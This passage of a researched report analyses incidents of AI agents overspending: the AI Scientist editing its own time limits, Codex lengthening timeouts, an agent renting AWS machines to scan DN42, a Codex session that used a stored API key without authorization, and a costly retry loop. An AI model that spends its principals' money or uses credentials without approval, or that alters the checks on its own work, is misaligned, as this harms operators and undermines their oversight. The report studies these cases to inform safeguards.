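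The Nature paper also tests how more computing affects the quality of the generated papers. The researchers varied the number of nodes in the tree from 5 to 30, produced 30 papers at each setting and scored them with the automated reviewer. Scores rose with the number of nodes, though by less than one point on a ten-point scale. The University of British Columbia's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) likewise says that the researchers could improve the system's papers with better models or by "simply giving it more compute resources".

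This indirectly supports the idea that an agent of this kind can gain from using more resources. The experiment varied the number of attempts, not the time allowed for each, and a model assigned the scores instead of human readers. The gains were still positive at 30 nodes, and a score that leaves out cost gives no reason to stop there. In this system the researchers choose the number of nodes, so the people who pay for it decide how much to spend.

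Neither publication lists the time-limit edits among the system's weaknesses. The limitations section of the Nature paper mentions naive ideas, faulty implementations and invented citations, and calls in general terms for research on keeping open-ended exploration safe. The university's statement mentions underdeveloped ideas and inaccurate citations. To learn about the edits, readers have to go to the 2024 paper or to the collection of anecdotes, where Dharna and colleagues treat them as a model altering the constraints on its own testing.

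Other developers have built safeguards that would have caught most of this. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), another automated research system, runs each experiment in a container with a default time limit of 5 to 10 minutes. Before the code runs, a checker rejects any script that calls os.system or any of several similar functions, which would have blocked the relaunch. The system's published limits cover memory and time but not disk space, although it deletes each container after use. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), agents propose changes to their own harness, so it matters more who can edit the limits. A protected core of the program holds the limits and rejects any edit that changes its files. It also ends an agent's run at the next model call once the agent's spending reaches a cap. The agent cannot raise this cap, but it can exceed it by the cost of whatever it has already started.

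### GPT-5-Codex and trained persistence

A year after the AI Scientist, OpenAI found a milder form of the same behavior in Codex, its widely used coding agent. Users had complained that Codex was getting worse after the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, in September 2025, and some reported that tasks took much longer than expected. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo and the Codex team, describes OpenAI's investigation. Response times had improved overall, but in a few of the sessions that users had sent in, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer timeouts. The team explained that they had designed GPT-5-Codex to be "very persistent" and acknowledged that raising timeouts in this way can be inefficient.

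The model raised a timeout that it had set itself and was not getting around anyone else's limit. Waiting for a command uses no tokens, so the delay mainly used the user's time and the resources of the machine running the command.

Raising a timeout after each failure can be sensible. Suppose a command needs T minutes, where T is more than one, and starts from scratch every time. An agent that keeps retrying with a one-minute timeout will never finish. If it instead doubles the timeout after each failure, its failed attempts will take less than 2T minutes, and the whole process less than 3T. For a command that needs 20 minutes, the attempts of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes fail, and the next one succeeds, for a total of 51 minutes.

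If a command is stuck, however, doubling the time limit after each timeout can waste many hours. A program waiting for a keypress will wait forever, and ten attempts, starting with a one-minute limit, take 1,023 minutes, or about 17 hours. A persistent agent therefore has to tell a slow command from a stuck one, for instance by checking whether it is still producing output. In its response, OpenAI promised models that would be better at handling long-running and interactive processes, and did not propose a limit on retries.

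Training that encourages persistence is a third possible explanation for overspending, alongside an objective that omits resource use and a prompt that doesn't show it. Developers want agents that keep going after an error, and they can train for this. If they reward finished tasks and don't penalize time, they create the problem Russell describes, an objective that omits a resource, before anyone writes a prompt. But training may also produce a habit of retrying whether or not another attempt is worthwhile. An agent that weighs only its chance of success should lengthen the time limit when more time might help and try something else when the command is stuck. An agent with the habit would lengthen the limit in both cases. Tibo's team reports only a few example sessions and does not describe how the commands failed, so the evidence isn't enough to tell which kind of agent it observed.

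There is slight evidence that these agents gave some weight to waiting time. A timeout is only an upper limit, so a longer one adds no delay when a command finishes early. An agent that ignored waiting time would have little reason to start with a short timeout and then raise it. GPT-5-Codex seems to have done this, as the AI Scientist did when it went from two hours to four.

Trained persistence does not explain the AI Scientist's behavior well. Lu and colleagues used general-purpose models from 2024, and much of the persistence came from the harness, which sent each error back to the model and prompted it to try again, up to a fixed number of attempts. In Codex, the model decides when to stop trying, so trained persistence can use up much more compute, money and time.

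## The AWS bill from an agent's scan of the DN42 network

The AI Scientist and Codex mostly used time and storage on machines that were already running. An agent with access to a cloud account can also rent new ones. In May 2026, an agent rented machines while trying to join DN42, a small network that hobbyists run for practice. After about a day, its operator reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

Most of what is known about the incident comes from *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a post that collects chat logs, the agent's messages and the operator's remarks. It was published on 13 May, four days after the agent first appeared. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a seller of software for controlling agents, points out that outsiders can't easily check the records behind the post, because some require a sign-in and others are missing from the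 public archive. The reported size of the bill relies on the operator's own account.

### The request to join

DN42 (Decentralized Network 42) works like a miniature internet. Members link their own small networks through encrypted tunnels and run the routing and naming systems that internet providers use. Some like the technology, and others want practice before running a real network. To register, a newcomer reads a guide, adds a few files to a shared repository and submits them as a pull request, a proposed change that volunteers review.

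On 9 May an account named JertLinc3522 skipped these steps and posted a request for help. It introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to join DN42 and create an index of the network. Its instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to do the registration. Its user had set a deadline for the following week, when the AWS key they had supplied would expire.

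The volunteers told the agent to read the guide and closed the request. When it answered that it couldn't write code without its operator's explicit permission, they told it to ask. The operator said yes, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post based on Lan Tian's account and drafted with AI help. Later that day the agent submitted a pull request with a plan for scanning the network.

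Scans are fairly common in DN42. Lan Tian writes that many members don't object to them, since a scan from outside can reveal a badly configured firewall. Members who scan usually announce it on the mailing list first, let others opt out and limit their scans to a reasonable rate.

### The machines and the bill

The agent chose five AWS m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a network connection rated at 22.5 gigabits per second (Gbps). It added load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand. Together the machines were supposed to scan the network every hour at 100 Gbps.

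InfoQ quotes the agent as wanting to scan "with redundancy and fail-over capacity". The agent also argued that powerful machines would finish each scan quickly and so keep its data gathering "unobtrusive". But faster scans would have been more disruptive for members. Many of them run their part of DN42 on small rented servers with connections of 100 megabits per second (Mbps) to 1 Gbps, so the planned traffic was at least a hundred times what any one of these servers could receive.

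The agent rented the machines before the volunteers had accepted its registration. It then reminded them several times that the machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

After about 24 hours the operator noticed several charges on their credit card, stopped the agent and wrote on the pull request that the cost was too high. About an hour later an email to the DN42 mailing list gave the amount as $6,531.30 and asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The members refused. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894.

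Some readers wondered whether the incident was staged. On the first day, before anyone had mentioned a bill, a member called Aerath wrote in the network's chat channel that the message didn't sound much like an agent and that the talk of deadlines suggested a scam, though Aerath couldn't see what anyone would gain. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, couldn't tell whether it was real or "an extraordinary piece of performance art". The appeal for cryptocurrency makes a scam more plausible, but the operator later volunteered the lower figure, which somebody seeking donations had no reason to mention. The incident is probably real, but the amounts are the least certain part of it.

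### Who chose the machines and who approved them

According to InfoQ, the agent decided that the job required five large machines. The operator also blamed the agent and apparently thought this justified a refund, writing that "the mistake was from AI agent not from Human". The AI-assisted blog post holds the operator responsible, for giving an unsupervised agent a way to spend money without setting a limit.

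These accounts disagree more about blame than about facts. The operator supplied a key with full access to AWS and presumably expected the agent to use it. But the only permission the blog post describes was to write to the repository, and it came before the agent presented its plan for the machines, so the spending was unbudgeted.

More importantly, the agent and its operator gave different accounts of what the money was spent on. The agent described a deliberate design with five machines. The operator later explained that the agent had deployed the same CloudFormation template many times. CloudFormation is an AWS service that takes a text file, called a template, and creates all the machines and other resources listed in it as a unit called a stack. If someone resubmits the template as an update to the existing stack, AWS changes only what differs, but if they submit it under a new name,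 AWS builds a second complete set and charges for both. Each time this happened, the account gained another group of machines, load balancers and functions.

Estimated costs support the operator's explanation. A machine of this type costs roughly $2 to $3 an hour, depending on the region, so five of them cost between $240 and $360 for a full day, about a twentieth of the bill. One member, refusing the donation request, complained of agents "spinning up 30 aws servers", which would mean six copies of the stack if the number is literal. Even 30 machines running for 24 hours would have cost at most about $2,200. The remainder must have come from further copies, from the load balancers and functions, or from traffic leaving AWS, which AWS charges for by the gigabyte. An itemized bill would be needed to tell how much each contributed.

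### An index that could never be complete

According to the DN42 wiki, the network uses the IPv4 range 172.20.0.0/14 and the IPv6 range fd00::/8. Addresses in IPv4, the older format, have 32 bits. The "/14" means that the first 14 are fixed, which leaves 18 free and gives 2^18, or 262,144, addresses. Addresses in IPv6, the newer format, have 128 bits, so the "/8" range has 120 free bits and 2^120 addresses.

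The smallest IPv6 ping, a message sent to check whether a machine is there, takes 48 bytes, or 384 bits. A 100 Gbps connection can carry about 260 million of these a second. The table shows how long it would take to send one to every address, ignoring replies and all other overhead.

| Range | Addresses | Time at 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| All of DN42's IPv4 range | 262,144 | About a thousandth of a second |
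| One IPv6 subnet (/64) | 1.8 × 10^19 | About 2,200 years |
| One member's IPv6 network, at the usual size (/48) | 1.2 × 10^24 | About 150 million years |
| All of fd00::/8 | 1.3 × 10^36 | About 1.6 × 10^20 years |

The last figure is more than ten billion times the age of the universe. Burble, one of the maintainers, made a rough estimate in the chat for a single subnet and also got on the order of a thousand years.

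The blog post says that the agent proposed to scan the whole of fd00::/8, but Lan Tian's post suggests a narrower plan. When members asked the agent how long the scan would take, its answer apparently included a calculation for fd00::/8 and a separate part headed "What I actually scan". A workable index would start from addresses that probably exist, such as those in the registry, the routing table or the network's naming system, and some of that information may already have been available. Aerath asked in the chat whether public copies of the routing data and websites for browsing the registry already covered it, though burble doubted that the routing data was available outside DN42.

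The five machines were far too few to scan the full range and more than the agent needed for a list of known addresses. Finishing the full range in an hour would have taken about 10^24 clusters like the one it rented, while a single cheap server could have scanned the known addresses. Testing 1,000 common ports (the numbered entry points for services such as web or mail) on every IPv4 address in DN42 takes 262 million probes of 40 bytes each. At 100 Mbps that is about 14 minutes of traffic, and even if the encrypted tunnels tripled it, the scan would fit into an hour. InfoQ reports a similar estimate from the community, that a $5-a-month server could have handled the job, and the reported bill would have paid for such a server for more than a century.

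An impossible goal can still lead to open-ended spending, and in principle Russell's prediction applies most strongly to this kind of goal. Each machine-hour checks as many new addresses as the one before, and the range is too large to come close to exhausting, so returns never diminish. An agent that gave no weight to cost would therefore always have a reason to rent another machine. Even a tiny weight on cost would stop it from renting the first, because a day of scanning at 100 Gbps covers less than one part in 10^22 of the range.

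The agent's behaviour doesn't fit this well. It chose only five machines, although AWS rents machines of the same family with four times as many processors. It also seems to have chosen too few to reach its own target of 100 Gbps. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance network bandwidth*, machines of this size can use only half their rated bandwidth for traffic to the internet, so the five could have sent about 56 Gbps, and reaching 100 Gbps would have taken nine. An agent maximizing bandwidth regardless of cost should have noticed this limit.

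The scan of DN42 seems never to have started. When the operator stopped the agent, they were still asking the volunteers to accept the pull request, and the machines had done no work on the index. The impossibility of a full scan can therefore explain why the agent ordered such large machines, but not why the bill grew while they waited. That impossibility would have mattered more once the scan began. The plan was to repeat the scan every hour, so even a modest version would have continued indefinitely.

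### What the members of DN42 did

Once the volunteers had seen the scanning plan, Lan Tian writes, a "silent consensus" formed in the chat channel to waste the agent's tokens and its operator's AWS resources. Some members tried to make it send traffic out of AWS, which would have added directly to the bill. Others gave it pointless work or false information. Burble sent it to a tarpit, a website that traps automated readers with endless meaningless text. The tarpit was made to look like burble's own blog, and the agent reported that the page "simply displays an enumeration of random words" and contained no feedback it could use.

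Someone asked for a way to opt out of the scan, a reasonable request under DN42's customs. In response, the agent searched the chat channel for users and built a website that gave participants a "Network Color and Happiness Level". It had also started a subagent to join the chat, which especially amused commenters on Hacker News.

All this makes the incident weak evidence about how agents spend money when left alone. The members' prodding can't explain the agent's original choice of five machines, because the agent proposed them before the members agreed to waste its resources. But the prodding could well have affected everything afterwards. The members kept the agent busy for a day when they might have rejected the pull request and ignored it, and any traffic they provoked was charged to the operator's account.

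They may even have contributed to the duplicate stacks by accident. The agent revised parts of its plan in response to objections, and redeploying its template under a new name after each revision would produce the kind of duplication that the operator described. That is a guess, since the operator didn't explain what prompted each deployment. The $6,531.30 was for AWS infrastructure and didn't include the tokens wasted in conversation.

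### What drove the spending

Large machines could have seemed useful to an agent that believed a faster scan was better, and its demand for fail-over capacity resembles the extra safeguards in Yudkowsky's cauldron example. But the large machines would not have helped, because the members' connections would have limited the scan, and the agent could have learned this from the people it was talking to. The duplicate stacks, six copies of an idle cluster, had no such purpose, and nobody has suggested that the agent intended them. Like the AI Scientist's relaunching script, they look like a programming error that nothing in the system caught.

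As predicted, the spending continued until something outside the agent stopped it. The expiry of the AWS key would not have stopped it, because machines that are already running keep running and adding charges after the key that started them expires. At a constant rate, seven days would have cost about $45,700.

The agent's response to cost is harder to judge. It hurried the volunteers by pointing out that the machines cost money while they waited. It could have shut the machines down and restarted them within minutes once it had permission to join. An agent that gave any weight to its operator's money would probably have done that after a few hours, which suggests that this one gave cost little or no weight.

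A more innocent explanation is that the agent knew only about its five intended machines. It would then have put the cost of waiting at $10 to $15 an hour, and paying that for a while was not absurd when approval seemed close. The real average was about $272 an hour, roughly twenty times as much. A log showing whether the agent ever listed the machines in the account, or looked up a price, would help to decide between these explanations.

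Of the three possible causes, a bad estimate has the most support. It explains the size of the machines. If the operator is right about the template, a related failure to keep track of what was already running explains most of the cost. The goal explains why the agent wanted a fast, repeated scan. Prodding by the members probably lengthened the episode and may have raised the bill, but nobody can now work out by how much.

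### What changed afterwards

When the operator stopped the agent, they promised to start a smaller one with a restricted AWS key "for peering" (connecting to other members) and a strict scanning limit of 100 Mbps. Kelly notes that nobody has shown that the operator put these limits in place.

The restricted key would have been the more useful of the two, since permissions don't depend on the delayed billing data. Kelly also mentions service quotas, which cap how many resources of a given kind an account can have. A quota would have stopped the duplicates at a fixed number even if each copy had used cheap machines. The public record doesn't show whether the operator had set a budget alert. Kelly argues that tools that meter an agent's model calls would not have helped, because renting a machine is a call to AWS and not to a model provider.

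A limit of 100 Mbps would have protected the members' connections but would not have protected the operator from high charges. A machine sending continuously at that rate transfers about a terabyte a day, which costs nearly $100 a day at AWS's usual price of around nine cents a gigabyte.

According to InfoQ, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42's members banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people can take part.

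## The Codex session that switched to paid requests at its usage limit

Unlike the DN42 agent, whose operator had given it an AWS key to use, a Codex session in July 2026 spent about $453 in one day through a key that the user had stored in the project for another program. The user, who posts on OpenAI's developer forum as dev112, describes the incident in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026). This single user's report relies on a session transcript and a billing export that dev112 kept and quotes from, but nobody else has published a check of either. OpenAI's staff closed the thread, saying that internal teams were reviewing the issue.

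### The task and the bill

The user split the analysis of a large collection of images and videos among ten Codex sessions on a ChatGPT subscription. The sessions used GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, at its highest reasoning effort. Each had a written brief that told it to keep working until its batch was complete. They seem to have run in goal mode, in which a user sets one objective and Codex works towards it for hours unless the user pauses it or a token budget runs out (Vaughan, 2026, *Goal Mode*).

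One session, s07, wrote four scripts that sent items to metered APIs for analysis, and a fifth to audit the results. The scripts read their keys from the project's .env file, a plain-text file of settings and secrets. The file held one key each for OpenAI's API and Google's Gemini. In the first account, the file was in the folder where the agent was working, but the user later said that s07 was running a few levels further down and had gone up to the top of the project to get the keys.

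The billing export shows 1,917 requests to OpenAI on 19 July, all through one key, using 62.2 million tokens. The average request used about 32,000 tokens and cost about 24 cents. The model was GPT-5.5, for which Crosley, who maintains a guide to Codex, lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The bill can be recalculated from these prices and the token counts.

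| | Tokens in total | Tokens per request | Cost per request at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 56.3 million | 29,400 | 14.7 cents |
| Output | 5.9 million | 3,100 | 9.2 cents |
| Both | 62.2 million | 32,400 | 23.9 cents |

At list prices, the requests total about $458, close to the $453 on the user's dashboard. They therefore got almost no discount for cached input. The scripts sent new material each time, whereas an agent's own loop mostly rereads old text.

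The Gemini key also incurred charges in the same hours, but the user's live application used that key too, so nobody can say how much of the Gemini bill came from s07. The OpenAI account recharged automatically from the user's card three times, for $329.25 in total. Its July spending reached $812.47, above the configured limit of $600, which worked only as an alert. Without the $453, the month would have come to about $359.

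### What the brief left out

The brief's list of prohibitions included the ChatGPT web interface but not the metered API. The user had no plan to use the API and so never thought to forbid it.

OpenAI had described this weakness ten days earlier in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which says that misaligned behaviour in coding generally comes from eagerness to finish the task and from assuming that "actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". A model that makes this assumption treats anything missing from a list of prohibitions as allowed, and may even take a ban on one route to OpenAI's models as a sign that the other routes are fine.

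One of the card's examples resembles what s07 did. A user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a pipeline running, and a job on a remote machine could not read its cloud files. The model searched hidden credential stores on the local machine, copied an access-token file and two others to the remote machine, and restarted the job. OpenAI suspects that such behaviour comes partly from the model's persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, and has seen more of it when the system prompt stresses persistence. The s07 session ran at the highest effort setting with instructions to keep going.

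OpenAI calls the absolute rates low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the rate of serious cases at 0.00251, or about one coding task in 400. Serious cases are those a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI estimated the rate by having the model continue its employees' past coding sessions with simulated tools, so the rate for outside customers may differ.

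OpenAI's published rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), forbid acquiring resources without explicit authorization. A model and its user should agree on a scope that covers, among other things, how much time and money the model may spend. If the model can't finish the task within that scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval. In one example, an assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 before booking a business trip. By this standard, s07 should have asked. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models don't yet fully behave this way, and dev112's sessions started without an agreed spending limit.

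### Which came first, the limit or the scripts

The title of the post puts the usage limit before the scripts, and the user wrote in the thread that the scripts were the next thing in the transcript after the limit message. The cited line numbers don't support this order. Code from one of the scripts is in lines 1 to 17 of the transcript, while the limit message is at the end, from line 4,434 on.

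It would also have been hard for the agent to switch to paid requests after reaching the limit, because the model writes the scripts and stops answering once a session has used up its quota. In the normal agent loop, the quota error goes to the harness, which then stops. This conflicts with one commenter's guess that the agent had read the error message, looked in the .env file and found a key. The user's later posts fit the normal loop better. In them, dev112 says that the main session did stop at the limit message, where Codex offers a choice between waiting and paying, and that nobody chose to pay.

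So s07 probably wrote the scripts while it still had quota and hit the limit later. The reverse is still possible, because the transcript seems to begin mid-session, and the session could have hit an earlier limit and then resumed. Codex's request log might have shown which came first, but the entries for those hours were gone by the time the user looked.

The order affects what the case is evidence of. If the limit came first, the agent worked around a barrier, as the title suggests. If the scripts came first, there may have been no barrier, and the agent may have chosen a script as the sensible way to analyse more than a thousand items. Apart from the cost, a script would have been sensible, because it doesn't resend a growing conversation with every image. The agent might also have seen its quota running low and planned ahead, but none of the quoted lines mentions the quota or money.

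One line does suggest a workaround. Before sending requests, s07 recorded the status "dns_fallback_ready" for OpenAI's API address. DNS turns names such as api.openai.com into numerical addresses. The user reads the line as a check that the route was open, but "fallback" may mean that an ordinary lookup had failed and s07 had found another way to get the address. In that case, s07 worked around a network problem rather than a usage limit.

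### Why Codex's log showed none of the calls

The user checked Codex's log of the requests it sends to OpenAI and found subscription traffic but no metered calls. Codex had run the scripts as child processes, which are separate programs that another program starts. Each script read the key and contacted the API itself, so its calls did not appear in Codex's log. The user discovered the spending on the billing dashboard.

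The explanation is sound, but the log is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the entries for the hours in question were no longer there. The billing data are stronger evidence. They list a dated version of GPT-5.5, although the session itself ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and dev112 points out that Codex usage under a subscription never appears on the API bill in that form. OpenAI's support staff said that if a Codex workflow ran local scripts that called the API with the user's key, OpenAI bills that traffic as API usage. OpenAI could also have kept a record of the individual requests, but the user had not turned on that logging, and it doesn't work retroactively.

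### Whether the spending had a bound

The scripts had several limits. The s07 session began with a pilot of six items. By default, the script whose settings the user quotes sent one request at a time, tried each item at most three times and capped each answer at 24,000 tokens. The session designed the video script so that it would not start until all 1,367 results from an earlier stage existed, and would not overwrite files that other sessions might be using.

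These limits kept the work orderly and capped its cost. With three attempts for each of 1,367 items, that stage could send at most 4,101 requests through one provider, which would cost about $970 at the average price. The day's total for OpenAI was 1,917 requests, including the pilot, any retries and whatever the other scripts sent. That is about 1.4 requests for each item in that stage, which looks consistent with a program working through a list.

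The agent may not have kept to all of the cautious default settings. It sent 1,917 requests in a day, an average of one every 45 seconds for 24 hours. Sending them one at a time would have required the scripts to run almost without a break, so the agent may have raised the concurrency setting or run several scripts at once. None of the quoted settings limits the total cost. After the pilot, s07 had enough information to calculate a limit. Six items at 24 cents each cost about $1.40, so the full stage would cost roughly $320. That would have been a good time to stop and ask, and a person could have answered in seconds.

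For a list like this, the total is weak evidence of whether the agent considered cost. If each analysis is worth more than 24 cents to the user, an agent that weighs cost would run every item, and so would one that ignores it. Their choices would differ only if an analysis is worth less than that, or if waiting is cheaper. According to the limit message, the subscription would work again on 25 July. If it could have covered the remaining items, the $453 saved at most six days of waiting.

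Russell's prediction therefore fits only in part. The goal left out the cost and the spending helped with the task, as the prediction requires. But the spending ended the same day, without reaching an outside limit. The user doesn't report whether the batch had finished by then or somebody stopped the scripts.

*Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, a report by another Codex user, describes an overnight run that came much closer to unbounded spending. The agent kept enlarging its own task, from 35 files and folders to 112. It used up the rest of the user's weekly allowance and then $700 in extra credits, with almost nothing to show for it, before a spending cap stopped it. The s07 session had a fixed list, so the list and the retries limited its spending.

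### Readings offered in the thread

The user thinks that nothing malfunctioned, and that the agent pursued the goal competently and used a payment method nobody had asked it to use. This fits the pilot, the audit script and the orderly sequence of stages. But it does little to explain why the agent never asked about the cost, as a competent contractor would have.

A commenter suggested that the switch came from a habit. Codex often tries another route when one fails, such as connecting to GitHub with a different protocol, and users usually want this. The user agreed and added that none of those GitHub routes costs money. Another participant had seen the habit cause trouble elsewhere, when a model replaced Google Maps imagery with a regional dataset because Google's terms don't allow machine learning, and the developer found out only when errors appeared. However, this explanation requires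 that something blocked Codex first. If s07 wrote its scripts before it reached the limit, the only remaining obstacle that could explain them is the possible network problem.

A third participant wrote that "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost". dev112 thought this a better summary than anything in the original post. It also fits either order of events, because an agent that treats having a key as permission to use it will do so whether or not something is blocking it. An employee who knows where the company card is kept still needs approval to buy something with it. A project's .env file contains the credentials for paid requests but doesn't specify who may use them or how much they may spend.

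Other participants blamed the user for leaving the keys where the agent could reach them, and one compared them to house keys under a rug. The user, dev112, accepted responsibility for the setup and could have prevented the charge, but had never agreed to pay for the Codex sessions beyond the subscription. A Semafor columnist, by contrast, had let Codex top up its credit without setting a limit, and found that OpenAI was charging $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days. Jenkins had likewise approved the $1,000 refills without capping the total.

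### Whether coding agents ask before they spend

The user had expected s07 to ask because, as they recalled, Claude Code had over several years always either asked or found a free method when money might be involved. No logs support this recollection, and the two products were doing different tasks. Their settings may also explain the difference in behavior as much as their models do.

By default, Codex would also have stopped. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the commands Codex runs, and any programs they start, have no network access unless the user grants it, and Codex asks before it edits files outside its working folder. The s07 session reached two companies' APIs and wrote its scripts at the top of the project, several levels above its own folder, so somebody had either loosened these settings or approved the steps. The user never states which settings the sessions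 used, so the claim that all this lay within the agent's default capabilities is doubtful.

Even an approval of network access would not have authorized the spending, because the request looks the same whether a script will download a free package or buy $300 of analysis. Codex can also pass such requests to a second model for automatic review. OpenAI's list of what that reviewer looks for includes data leaks, probing for credentials, lasting damage to security and destructive actions, but not spending.

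Claude Code has since moved in the same direction. In August 2026 Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a classifier would decide on most actions instead of prompting the user. The classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. According to a guide by claudefa.st, the mode allows Claude Code by default to read a .env file and send the credentials in it to the matching API. It would probably also allow scripts like those of s07. A user who wants Claude Code to stop at such a point can write a rule telling it to ask, which Anthropic says takes effect before the classifier.

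The software around the model can also run up charges without a decision by the model. Anthropic warns that if a computer has an Anthropic API key in its settings, Claude Code uses that key and bills the API even when the user has a subscription. Claude Code does ask about this at setup. An early version of Codex apparently did something similar without asking. The user who posted *Unexpected API charges from Codex CLI despite ChatGPT login* had logged in with a subscription, but Codex took a key from each project's .env file and ran up about $10 in charges. The problem went away after an upgrade. In both cases, programmers had written the software to use any key it could find.

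The available tests don't show whether coding agents ask before they start spending. OpenAI tests whether its models ask for confirmation when they operate a computer for someone, but there the model follows a confirmation policy in its instructions. Another OpenAI test detects unnecessary requests for permission. Anthropic's controlled study of auto mode, with 1,053 paid participants, tested whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Developers have a reason to discourage questions because, as the *Model Spec* points out, users who must confirm every trivial step get used to confirming everything.

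One participant in the thread proposed a prompt to authorize a fixed sum for the task when Codex moves from a subscription to paid requests. The user liked the fixed sum but noted that the scripts would never have triggered the prompt, because they ran outside Codex's own payment process. The user thought protection required either a separate budget for each key or keys that the agent can't read.

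Codex can already do some of this. OpenAI documents a setting that makes chosen files, such as local secrets, unreadable to the agent. Another setting limits network access, including that of child processes, to a list of approved addresses. A list without api.openai.com should have stopped the calls to OpenAI, but that is the address allowed in OpenAI's sample list.

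## Agents that repeat paid calls or start other agents

The scripts in the Codex case tried each item at most three times, so the length of the list limited the bill. An accounting agent that came to light in September 2026 had no such limit. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) reports that a global financial-services company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, with permission to read and change its billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted null (a marker for a missing value), and when the tool it called to format the record failed, it kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour, without any interference from an attacker, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

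Churchill, who runs a fleet of unattended agents at Workloft Labs, tells the story secondhand. It comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security firm, on what its investigators and Google's threat researchers saw in the field. Pogorelec (2026) covered it for the news site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The company in the story is anonymous, so outsiders can't examine its logs.

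This does not seem to have been a simple loop. The calls averaged about $3.33 each and came about four times a second, which is too fast for an agent that takes one step at a time. Either the agent ran many calls at once or a program made them on its behalf. At Claude Opus 5's list price, $3.33 buys 667,000 tokens of fresh input, which seems far too much for one attempt at one record. Churchill writes that each attempt set off another burst of paid calls, so the agent may have decided to try again far fewer than 15,000 times.

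### What the repair would have had to be worth

Under the stopping rule for retries, an agent gave up after 15 failures when each attempt cost $3 and success was worth $50. At $3.33 per attempt, it would give up after 13 failures, having spent $43.

After n failures, the rule allows another attempt at cost c only while success is worth more than c × (n + 2), which is the money already spent plus the price of two more attempts. An agent that follows the rule therefore stops when its spending gets close to the value of the task. The rule would have permitted everything the accounting agent spent only if correcting the record was worth about $50,000, whether the 15,000 calls were separate attempts or made up 150 attempts at $333 each. Some errors in a financial ledger do cost that much, but one unreadable field rarely does.

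The rule also allows too many retries for this kind of fault. It treats every success rate as equally likely initially, but a corrupted field will often make the same tool fail every time. Suppose instead that the agent starts by assuming a 50% chance that the fault is permanent, and that otherwise each attempt would work half the time. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(2 + 2^(n+1)), which is 1 in 10 after two failures and 1 in 18 after three. If the repair is worth $50, the agent should give up after three failures, having spent $10. After 20 failures, another attempt would make sense only if the repair were worth at least about $7 million.

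Churchill proposes a ceiling on spending and on the rate of calls, which the harness checks before each paid call. If the next call would cross the ceiling, the agent halts and a person is paged. The harness can count calls itself, so the ceiling doesn't depend on delayed billing data. Testing the agent with a corrupted record and a broken formatting tool, which is ordinary software practice, might well have exposed the loop. Churchill thinks no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem, since nobody attacked the agent, and that is true of tests that imitate attackers.

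### Loops that the harness causes

Sometimes the harness causes the repeated calls. In Codex's goal mode, the harness restarts the model when the model ends a turn before reaching the goal. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* explains how these restarts use up paid usage while the model is waiting. Two founders of the software company Relux Works wrote it with help from Claude Fable 5.1 and published it in September 2026.

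An agent waiting for a build, a test or another agent can end its turn and let the harness wake it when the job finishes, which uses no tokens in the meantime. Or it can poll, checking repeatedly, and each check sends the whole history back to the model. Codex 0.154 pushed agents towards polling. Its goal mode restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn and counted it as waiting only if it had checked on a running process. By default, only GPT-6 Astra had a tool for pausing.

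In the session that prompted the investigation, an agent running on another model, Muse Spark 1.3, was waiting for agents it had started. Over 48 minutes, goal mode launched 173 continuations, about one every 17 seconds. Each reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens, so the wait used at least 21 million tokens. The wait ended when the model's provider began refusing requests.

Relux Works estimates that an agent waiting for something else to finish can use 83 to 188 million input tokens an hour, compared with about half a million with a sensible method. OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal rate for cached input, and at GPT-5.5's cached rate those 83 to 188 million tokens cost $42 to $94.

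The founders also analyzed an archive of 3,808 sessions from July to September 2026. The 52 sessions that used goal mode, 1.4% of the total, accounted for half of all 59.2 billion input tokens. Goal sessions averaged about 570 million tokens each, and the others averaged about 8 million. People choose goal mode for their longest jobs, so not all of the difference is waste. The founders link their claims about the mechanism to Codex's public source code, so anyone can check them, but they haven't published the session logs behind the totals. They also withdrew a claim about how cached tokens count towards subscription limits after readers on Reddit objected. OpenAI doesn't publish that formula, so it's uncertain how much the polling contributed to the limits that the founders kept hitting.

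A running total of the cost would probably have helped little here, because the harness would have restarted the model 0.03 seconds after it read the figure. But the agent could have tried one of the workarounds that Relux Works recommends, a single call that waits for all the child processes at once. Relux Works also recommends switching on the pause tool for every model and giving each goal a token budget. The founders had not yet verified these changes at scale when they wrote the post.

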